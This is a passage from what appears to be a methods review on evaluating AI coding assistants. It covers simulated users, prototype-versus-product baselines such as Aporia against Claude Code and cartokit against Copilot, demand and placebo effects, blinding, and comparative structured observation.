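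Kim and colleagues built a simulator that extracts from each recording what the user wanted, what counted as acceptable and what prompted each request. It then writes new replies to a different agent. The researchers tested it on 89 sessions by comparing an agent told to avoid actions the real user had objected to with one told to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them won 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half, so the simulator responded to a difference that mattered to the real users.

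#### Sounding like a user and acting like one

Simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators saw pairs of sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so this result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points. But only four people made the 312 judgements, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

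Kim and colleagues then ran the same kind of simulator with a different model. In 96% of the replays, this version let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. Their own simulator did this in under 6% of replays, but in 52% it asked for work the real user had never requested.

Other comparisons of simulated users with real developers also give mixed results. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), about 60% of simulated follow-up messages contained all the requirements in the real developer's message, 30% matched partly and 11% did not match. *UserSWE* (2026) draws on 20,859 real sessions and finds that developers change their style from turn to turn, while existing benchmarks give the simulated user one fixed persona.

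#### Do the results match those with people?

The most direct comparisons of simulated users with people come from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators using the same agent on 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and rated the service more favourably. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

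Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the model behind the simulated customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of this gap, because the researchers classed tasks as hardest when all five simulated attempts had failed. The simulated results also matched results from speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely than results from speakers of Standard American English.

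A simulated user can distort a comparison by favouring one tool. If it raised every tool's success rate by 10 points, the difference between tools would stay the same. But an assistant that asks good questions, which help when a person forgets to mention a requirement, gains little from them if the simulated user states everything at once. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding, so the size of this bias in tool comparisons is unknown.

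Some evidence suggests that simulators can get rankings right. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated and human judgements ranked assistants similarly, but only for maths tutoring and document writing. Kim and colleagues used a simulator to rank five models on 58 coding tasks. Their ranking agreed with a public one based on real users' sessions for nine of the ten pairs of models. An earlier simulator's ranking agreed for eight, so the improvement rests on one pair. The order also depended on the tasks. GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks where no request depended on events during the session, but fourth on the rest.

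Kim and colleagues also showed 16 people replays of their own sessions with three different agents, and 14 changed how they ranked the agents. Participants said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them and another 38% partly did. But they read the replays rather than working with the agents, so their new rankings may not match their preferences when using the agents.

This kind of simulator reads everything the agent does and never edits a file itself. It is designed to ask only for what the original user asked for, though it doesn't always do so. It therefore can't show whether a tool's output is too long for people to check, whether they understand the code afterwards, or whether a better tool would encourage them to attempt more.

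Simulated users are more useful for planning a study. Researchers could run two tools on 200 candidate tasks, discard those that both tools finish without help, and roughly estimate how much one tool's advantage over the other varies from task to task. People could then do 20 of the remaining tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar combination, in which people do a sample of easier and harder tasks and researchers report whether the tools rank in the same order as they did with simulated users. If the order changes, researchers should use the results with people to judge which tool is better.

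## Comparing commercial tools with research prototypes

Researchers who design a new coding assistant often test it against a commercial product. The two tools differ in many ways besides the new idea, and the researchers built one of them. Adding participants and tasks makes the comparison more precise but not fairer.

### How products and prototypes differ

*The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) compared the features of 58 commercial coding assistants and 32 academic prototypes. The commercial products were complete tools, and the major ones, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, combined code completion, chat and agents. A prototype usually demonstrated a single innovation, such as explanations beside each suggested line of code.

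The two groups also had different aims. Vendors mostly advertised speed, while some academics deliberately slowed people down to make them think about the code. Products grew more alike as companies copied popular features, whereas researchers had to differ from earlier work to get published. These aims affect which outcome measures are fair. People will probably finish tasks more slowly with a prototype that makes them stop and think than with a product, but they may understand the code better.

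Lau and Guo classified the tools' features but did not test how well the tools worked. They report that more than a dozen new tools came out in the three months between their paper's submission and its final version, while they estimate that academics need 18 months to two years to build, test and publish a prototype. The best product available during a study may be out of date by the time the study is published.

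Several differences besides the new idea can affect the result.

| Difference | Usually favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Either | The tool with the stronger model has an advantage |
| Speed | Product | Vendors put more engineering into short waiting times |
| Polish | Product | Vendors fix confusing details after feedback from many customers |
| Reliability | Product, except on tasks that the prototype's builders have rehearsed | Customers have already found many of the faults |
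| Documentation | Product | It has manuals, videos and forum answers, though a good tutorial for the prototype narrows the gap |
| Familiarity | Product | Participants may use it every day |
| Researchers' stake | Prototype | Its builders choose the tasks and measures, and hope it will do well |

There is no reason to expect these advantages to cancel out. In *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (human–computer interaction), Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 researchers who had built systems that use language models. Seven said they stopped improving a system once it was good enough for a user study. That is a sensible use of a small team's time, but participants then compare an unpolished prototype with a finished product.

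Researchers can partly separate an idea from its rough execution by recording waits and crashes. Suppose people take 34 minutes with a prototype, including 6 minutes of waiting for replies, and 31 minutes with a product, including 2 minutes of waiting. The product is 3 minutes faster overall, but without the waits the prototype would take 28 minutes and the product 29. A buyer needs to compare the total times, while a designer deciding whether to develop the idea needs the times without waits. Those are only estimates, because people often use a wait to plan or read code. Researchers can also delay the faster tool's replies to match the slower one's, as the Copilot Arena team did with code suggestions.

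### Four possible baselines

Suppose researchers build a prototype agent that asks its user questions before it writes any code, and people take 30 minutes per task with it. Whether that is a good result depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Time with the baseline | Apparent effect of the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| The same prototype without the questions | 38 minutes | 8 minutes faster |
| A commercial agent on the same model | 33 minutes | 3 minutes faster |
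| The best product available, on a newer model | 26 minutes | 4 minutes slower |
| Each participant's usual tool | 29 minutes | 1 minute slower |

All four results can be true at once, because they answer different questions.

Using **the prototype with its new feature removed** as the baseline gives the clearest evidence about the feature, because model, speed and polish stay the same, as in the *Vibe-GUIDE* evaluation. However, the reduced version may be a tool nobody would want to use. If the researchers designed the whole interface around the questions, it may work badly without them, and the 8-minute difference would then exaggerate what the questions add to a well-designed agent.

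Comparing a prototype with **a commercial tool on the same model** shows whether, with that model, the prototype's way of working helps people more than an established one. The model can't explain any difference in results, but polish, familiarity or the prototype's other features still could. Felix Navarro and colleagues say they chose proprietary models partly to match the baseline, because comparing a system built on an open model with ChatGPT would add a confound.

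Comparing the prototype with **the best product available** shows whether someone free to choose any tool should choose the prototype today. Even if the prototype loses, its idea may still be good. In the example, a vendor might make the best product even faster by adding the questions to it, though only a further test could show that.

**The participant's usual tool** is the most realistic baseline for predicting what would happen if these people switched tools now. It is also the baseline that benefits most from familiarity. One person may usually use a chat window and another an agent, so the average result depends on which tools the participants use. Researchers should report results separately for each tool that enough participants use.

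A team that can run two baselines learns most by using the reduced prototype and the best product. Comparing the full prototype with the reduced one tests the idea, and comparing it with the product tests whether the idea makes up for all the other differences between them.

### Aporia against Claude Code

Coding agents fill in details that their users leave out. A developer might ask for access control in a program that manages conference papers, and the agent might let reviewers see authors' names without asking the developer. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that asks users yes-or-no questions about such details. The user's answers go into an editable list, the Decision Bank. Aporia writes tests for each decision, and when the user is satisfied with the list, it changes the code and runs the tests.

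Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, used both Aporia and Claude Code. They had a 10-minute tutorial and 25 minutes of work with each tool. One task was to control who could see which details of a paper, and the other was to give organisers a filtered, ranked list of possible reviewers. Both tasks were open-ended, so participants had to decide what the rules should be.

Kasibatla and colleagues controlled several of the differences in the table above. Both tools used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Aporia directs three copies of Claude Code, so the baseline was close to the prototype without its interface. The researchers varied the order of the tools and of the tasks, and called the tools Assistant-1 and Assistant-2.

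After each task, participants described their program's rules from memory, and the researchers checked each description against the code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open a paper's PDF. On average, 4.7% of the rules participants described after using Aporia conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. Workload did not differ significantly on any of five scales, though a study of 14 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

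#### Measures close to the design

Some of the results follow almost directly from Aporia's design. People made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, but each answer to one of its questions counted as a decision. The higher count confirms that the interface elicits decisions as intended, but not that people decided better. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

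Comparing descriptions with code is a much better test, because a Claude Code user could do equally well on it. But it is still close to what Aporia trains people to do. Someone who has just answered "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" has rehearsed part of the survey that follows. This rehearsal doesn't cancel the benefit, since developers need to know their program's rules, but the advantage might be smaller on questions Aporia had not raised, such as how the program stores its data.

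Aporia's questions may not be the reason its users described their code more accurately. Aporia tested every decision automatically, while Claude Code wrote tests for only five participants, four of whom had to ask for them. If the tests made the code match people's intentions more often, their descriptions would be more accurate even if they remembered nothing extra. A version of Aporia without the tests would separate the effect of the questions from that of the tests. Another useful condition would be Claude Code with an instruction to ask ten yes-or-no questions before coding, to see whether a line of text could replace much of Aporia's interface.

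#### How firm the numbers are

Participants described about 11 rules per task, so the percentages correspond to roughly 7 conflicts in total with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code. After adjusting for task and order, Kasibatla and colleagues estimated that conflicts were 79% less likely with Aporia (95% interval 45% to 92%). They do not list the participant as a factor in this calculation. One mistaken belief can cause several conflicts in the same person's description, so the interval is probably too narrow.

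The researchers also asked people how confident they were in their solution before and after they described it. The two ratings were significantly correlated when people used Aporia (0.70) but not when they used Claude Code (0.26). The researchers conclude that Aporia's users had thought their designs through more thoroughly. But a significant correlation for one tool and a non-significant one for the other do not establish that the tools differ. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of ratings as independent gives a p-value of about 0.16 for the difference between the correlations.

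#### Who had the advantage

Two of the authors ran the sessions. Kasibatla and colleagues are open about having chosen tasks with many decisions to make, and they do not claim that their approach suits bug fixing or other well-defined work. Aporia also had some disadvantages. It had no free-form chat, because the team built it "not to compete with conventional coding agents", and three participants had trouble changing direction partway through a task.

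The study makes it plausible that an agent's questions help people understand small, open-ended features they have just designed. A developer choosing between the two tools for a month's work would need a study whose tasks included bug fixes and unplanned changes.

### Cartokit against GitHub Copilot

Cartokit is a research prototype for making interactive maps. Users work with menus, buttons and sliders, and each change updates both the map and the JavaScript program that draws it. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), Ziegler, Cao and colleagues added a text box where users could also describe a change in words. A language model translated the description into the same kinds of edits that the menus make.

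Eighteen people, two-thirds of them data journalists, used three tools: the original cartokit, the version with the text box, and GitHub Copilot's web interface. Copilot and the text box both used GPT-5. With each tool, participants had up to 30 minutes to reproduce a different map from *The Washington Post*. Three people used the tools in each of the six possible orders.

| Result | Original cartokit | Cartokit with text box | Copilot on the web |
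|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | Over 30 min |
| Average workload (0–20) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in completion rates. Nine people finished with cartokit but not with Copilot, and nobody did the reverse. If both tools were equally likely to succeed, a split this one-sided would occur in about one study in 250.

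#### Two baselines with different answers

The new idea in this study was to combine menus with a text box for written instructions, so the original cartokit is the prototype without its new feature. Adding the text box did not save time. People were about 4 minutes slower with it (95% interval from 2 minutes faster to nearly 8 minutes slower), and they used it for only 6% of their edits. Both versions of cartokit did much better than Copilot, and the original did at least as well as the one with the text box, so the advantage over Copilot must come mostly from the map-making interface they share.

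Ziegler and colleagues used both Copilot and the original cartokit as baselines, and the comparison with cartokit showed that menus accounted for nearly all of the benefit. If they had used only Copilot, readers might have credited the combination of menus and text.

#### Tasks in the prototype's own domain

Cartokit can make only maps, and the tasks were to make maps that its menus could produce. Its design also prevents users from creating a program that doesn't run, whereas over half of Copilot's users received code that displayed nothing at least once. Combining two datasets by location would have been a harder test for cartokit, and one participant did not try such operations because cartokit's menus did not offer them.

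Participants used Copilot, a general tool, on a web page and copied its code into a separate online editor, a setup many programmers would not choose. Two people introduced errors by copying only part of a program. Using Copilot inside a code editor would have avoided much of this copying. The 50% completion rate therefore describes Copilot's web interface in August 2025 and later months of the study, when used by people who were all familiar with mapping or drawing software. Seven of the 18 participants had never programmed with a language model. The researchers found no relationship between such experience and success with Copilot, but with 18 people they could have detected only a strong one.

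The order in which participants used the tools may have slightly improved Copilot's results. Some participants who had used cartokit first borrowed its vocabulary for their Copilot prompts, asking for a "choropleth map", in which colours show values by area. Three of the four less experienced programmers who succeeded with Copilot had already used cartokit, and Ziegler and colleagues suggest that it taught them how to break down the task. That is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it, because two-thirds of all participants used some version of cartokit before Copilot, and about three of the four would be expected to have done so by chance.

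#### What the researchers claimed, and their later check

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to see how people program when they can use both menus and words, with the other tools as points of comparison. Maps were a reasonable choice for that purpose, and the study is informative about when people prefer a menu to a prompt. However, they write that they did not seek a definitive answer on which approach is "better" for developers' output, so quoting "100% against 50%" as a verdict on Copilot uses the study for a purpose they ruled out.

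In their limitations section, the researchers also discuss how quickly the baseline aged. In July 2026 they gave the three map tasks to Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8. It completed two without help and the third after two prompts from the first author, who knew the data. The tasks took about 7, 12 and 21 minutes, which is slower than most people were with cartokit, but the agent worked alone for nearly all of that time. The researchers expect that the results would be closer with an agent in place of Copilot.

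They also suggest that a new study would reach similar findings if it kept their rule of choosing tasks that people can complete with every tool but that no tool can complete alone. This rule gives participants something to do, but it leaves out the work where an agent is most useful to a buyer.

Suppose a newsroom makes ten maps a month, and an agent can make seven of them with 1 minute of a journalist's attention each. The other three take 15 minutes each with the agent, while every map takes 6 minutes with cartokit. In a study that used only the three difficult maps, cartokit would be 9 minutes faster per map. Over the whole month, however, the journalist would spend 52 minutes with the agent or 60 with cartokit. Researchers who apply the rule should therefore report how many candidate tasks each tool completed alone, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their later check.

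### Demand effects

In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how strongly participants favour a design they believe is the interviewer's own. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, some of them students at an elite scientific institute and the others auto rickshaw drivers.

In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 of the men the same 21-second video on two identical phones. She said that one phone used her new video player, and asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. Of the 200, 103 chose her phone, 41 chose the other, and 56 saw no difference. The bias was largest when a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator, with 35 choosing her phone and 7 the other. Students favored the interviewer's phone by about two to one.

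In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. Only 4 of 50 drivers preferred it when the interviewer did not connect herself with either video, but 27 of 50 did when the foreign interviewer said that video was hers. Among students, the number rose from 1 to 10 out of 50, so most still chose the better video.

Participants gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical videos. One student praised the frame rate of the interviewer's player and said it reduced blur. Dell and colleagues think that many participants sincerely saw a difference. Detailed comments in favour of a prototype are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

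Participants in most coding studies resemble the students more than the drivers. If two assistants were equally good and participants shared the students' bias, then in a 14-person study with no ties, about nine people would typically prefer the researchers' tool and five the other. The bias in coding studies could well be smaller. A programmer who has worked with a tool for half an hour knows much more about it than someone who has watched a short video. Researchers also rarely say which tool is theirs as plainly as this interviewer did, though participants can often guess.

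Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from any particular design and to favor facts over opinions. Ideally, even an outsider running the sessions should not know which tool the team built. Replacing the interviewer with software is not enough, because an experiment's design can reveal what the researchers expect. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) concludes that demand effects threaten the validity of even fully automated studies.

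Completion rates and times are safer than ratings, but they also depend on effort. In the cartokit study, six of the nine people who did not finish with Copilot gave up before the 30 minutes were over. Ziegler and colleagues had recruited some participants through the first author's professional network, and participants who knew that the researchers built cartokit might have felt less reason to persist with Copilot. There is no evidence that this happened, and Copilot's faults were enough to explain why people gave up, but an outside team could rule out this effect by running the comparison itself.

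### The AI placebo effect

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that makes patients feel better because they expect it to. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a non-existent AI could have a similar effect.

Participants rearranged jumbled letters into words. The researchers told some of them that a system was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, but no system did. In the first experiment, which analysed data from 255 people, one group was told that the system responded to their mistakes and another that an AI was reading their stress from a webcam. Only the first description significantly raised people's expectations and their later ratings of their own performance.

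The second experiment was more sensitive because all 75 people in the analysis worked both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with it and 21 without it. They solved 61% either way, but afterwards still rated their performance higher with the AI. Workload was slightly higher with the AI, but not significantly so.

Later results are mixed. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people expected to do better with a sham AI even when the researchers described it negatively. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a supposedly AI-supported computer mouse raised expectations but had no effect on performance, workload or usability ratings. The researchers suggest that the effect may not have lasted because people are familiar with mice. Expectations are therefore easy to raise, but ratings after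 use change only in some studies. None of these experiments found that an AI label improved average performance.

Placebo effects are less of a problem when a study compares two assistants than when it compares AI with no AI, because participants know that both tools use AI. Felix Navarro and colleagues mention AI-powered baselines as one way to deal with these effects. However, one tool can still sound newer or more advanced than the other. An introduction that calls one tool "a novel system that keeps you in control" and the other "a standard agent" raises expectations of the first. A famous brand can also raise expectations of a product.

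The strictest remedy is a placebo control, which Kosch and colleagues recommend considering. Participants use a sham version that appears to have the new feature but lacks its function. Suppose they rate the ordinary tool at 3.0 out of 5, the sham version at 3.6 and the working version at 3.9. Without the sham version, researchers would attribute the full 0.9-point difference to the feature, although participants' expectations could account for 0.6 points of it. Sham features are hard to build for coding assistants, since a developer would soon notice an agent that ignored her answers. They also require deception, which researchers must explain afterwards. It is usually more practical to introduce both tools in equally plain words and not to rely on ratings alone.

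### How far neutral names help

Giving the tools neutral names such as "Assistant-1" removes the effect of a brand and avoids telling participants which tool is the researchers' own. This works best when the tools look alike. If two models use the same chat window, most participants can judge them by little except the quality of their answers.

Neutral names help much less when the interfaces differ. The people who compared Aporia with Claude Code all used coding agents at least a few times a week. One assistant behaved like an ordinary agent and the other added question bubbles and a list of decisions to the editor, so participants could easily have guessed which one the researchers had invented. In the cartokit study, participants knew which product they were using, and one addressed Copilot by name when it fixed one thing and broke another.

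As with blinded graders, researchers can check the masking by asking participants which tool they think the team built. This question should come last, because it draws attention to the researchers' interest in the answer. In a study of 14 people, 11 or more would guess correctly by luck only about 3% of the time. If 13 guess correctly, readers should treat the preference ratings with caution.

If participants can tell from the interface which tool is the prototype, researchers can still hide the result they hope for. They might tell participants that each tool probably suits some tasks better than others and that the study aims to find out which. This is more believable than pretending that both tools come from the same source, and it makes criticism of either tool useful to the researchers. Researchers can also keep graders from knowing which tool was used, even when participants know.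 In the Aporia study, someone from outside the team could have matched descriptions to code without knowing which assistant had produced either.

### Whether prototypes should have to compete

Researchers have argued for almost two decades about whether publishing a new system should require a controlled comparison. Felix Navarro and colleagues recount the early objections. Dan Olsen in 2007 and Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton in 2008 warned that reviewers were coming to expect usability studies, especially controlled ones, at the expense of other kinds of research. In 2009 James Landay complained that reviewers' demands added two to four years of work, because researchers had to rebuild proprietary systems for comparison.

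Greenberg and Buxton distinguish between getting the design right, which means perfecting one design, and getting the right design, which means finding a direction worth pursuing. A timed comparison suits the first goal better than the second. An early prototype may lose because it is slow or its buttons are confusing, and researchers might then drop an idea that would have worked with better engineering. If publication depends on winning, researchers also have a reason to choose safe ideas and weak baselines.

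Landay's objection about rebuilding systems is somewhat weaker now that anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and agents make software cheaper to write. But researchers now face other costs. One author told Felix Navarro and colleagues that a technical comparison required for a paper's acceptance had cost about $20,000. Fourteen of the 18 authors thought that reviewers now expected both a user study and a technical evaluation of the language model's part in a system. Some described reviewers who expected a standard list of studies, including a comparative one, whatever the paper claimed.

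These interviews record how authors feel about their reviewers, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. The interviews also show that reviewers have some reason to worry that demonstrations include only the successful cases. Several authors did not want to report how unsystematically they had written their prompts. One recalled that a small change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop, a detail missing from the published paper.

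Researchers who write that an interface "improves understanding" are making a comparative claim, which a demonstration with satisfied users can't support. Dell and colleagues found that people preferred a worse video because it was the interviewer's, and Kosch and colleagues found that people thought a non-existent AI had helped them. Even a sound comparison with a reduced prototype doesn't show whether the benefit would remain in a product that already solves the problem another way. Lau and Guo note that sceptics think academic designs may not meet a compelling need and may be too complex for most people to adopt.

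One of the interviewed authors proposed that the evaluation should match the claim, a rule both sides can accept. A paper that introduces a new way of working needs to show that it is possible and explain what people did with it. A paper that claims a feature helps needs to compare the prototype with a version that lacks the feature. Only a paper that claims people would be better off switching to its prototype needs to compare it with the best product, and a research team rarely needs to make that claim about software it does not plan to maintain.

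### Comparative structured observation

*Comparative Structured Observation* (Mackay and McGrenere, 2025) describes a method for learning from a comparison without declaring a winner. As in a controlled experiment, each participant does comparable activities with at least two versions of a design. The researchers watch, then ask participants to compare the versions and reflect on them. The results are mainly qualitative, such as where people got stuck, what they noticed and what the next version should change.

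Mackay and McGrenere recommend the method for the middle phase of a design, when researchers have a well-founded hunch but no finished product. They state that it is not an experiment to test whether a feature improves performance. The activities should include rare or interesting problems as well as common ones. This mix helps researchers find ideas, but it does not represent ordinary work, so an average time across the tasks would mean little outside the study.

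Suppose a team has built an agent that shows its plan as a diagram. Twelve people each use the diagram and an ordinary written plan, in varied order, to change a program. In one case, the plan contains a mistake. If nine people miss the mistake in the written plan and say they stopped reading after the first page, the team has learned something useful, however long the tasks took. The written plan still has to be a good baseline, because people's comments on a badly written one would reveal little about diagrams.

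Kasibatla and colleagues describe their Aporia study as comparative structured observation, and some of its most useful findings are observations. Seven of the 14 participants began to doubt their design when they had to describe what they had made with Claude Code. One realised during the survey that they had approved the plan without considering papers at different stages of submission. Participants also hardly read the tests Aporia wrote, although its designers had expected them to, and relied instead on the Decision Bank, which they could take in at a glance.

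The same paper reports p-values and calls participants' understanding "significantly more accurate" with Aporia, as an experiment on performance would. Researchers can reasonably include counts in an observation study to show how common a problem was. But tasks that a team chose to bring out the effects of its design cannot also test that design neutrally. If the counts look promising, the next step is a separate experiment with new participants, tasks from a wider range of work and a primary outcome named in advance.
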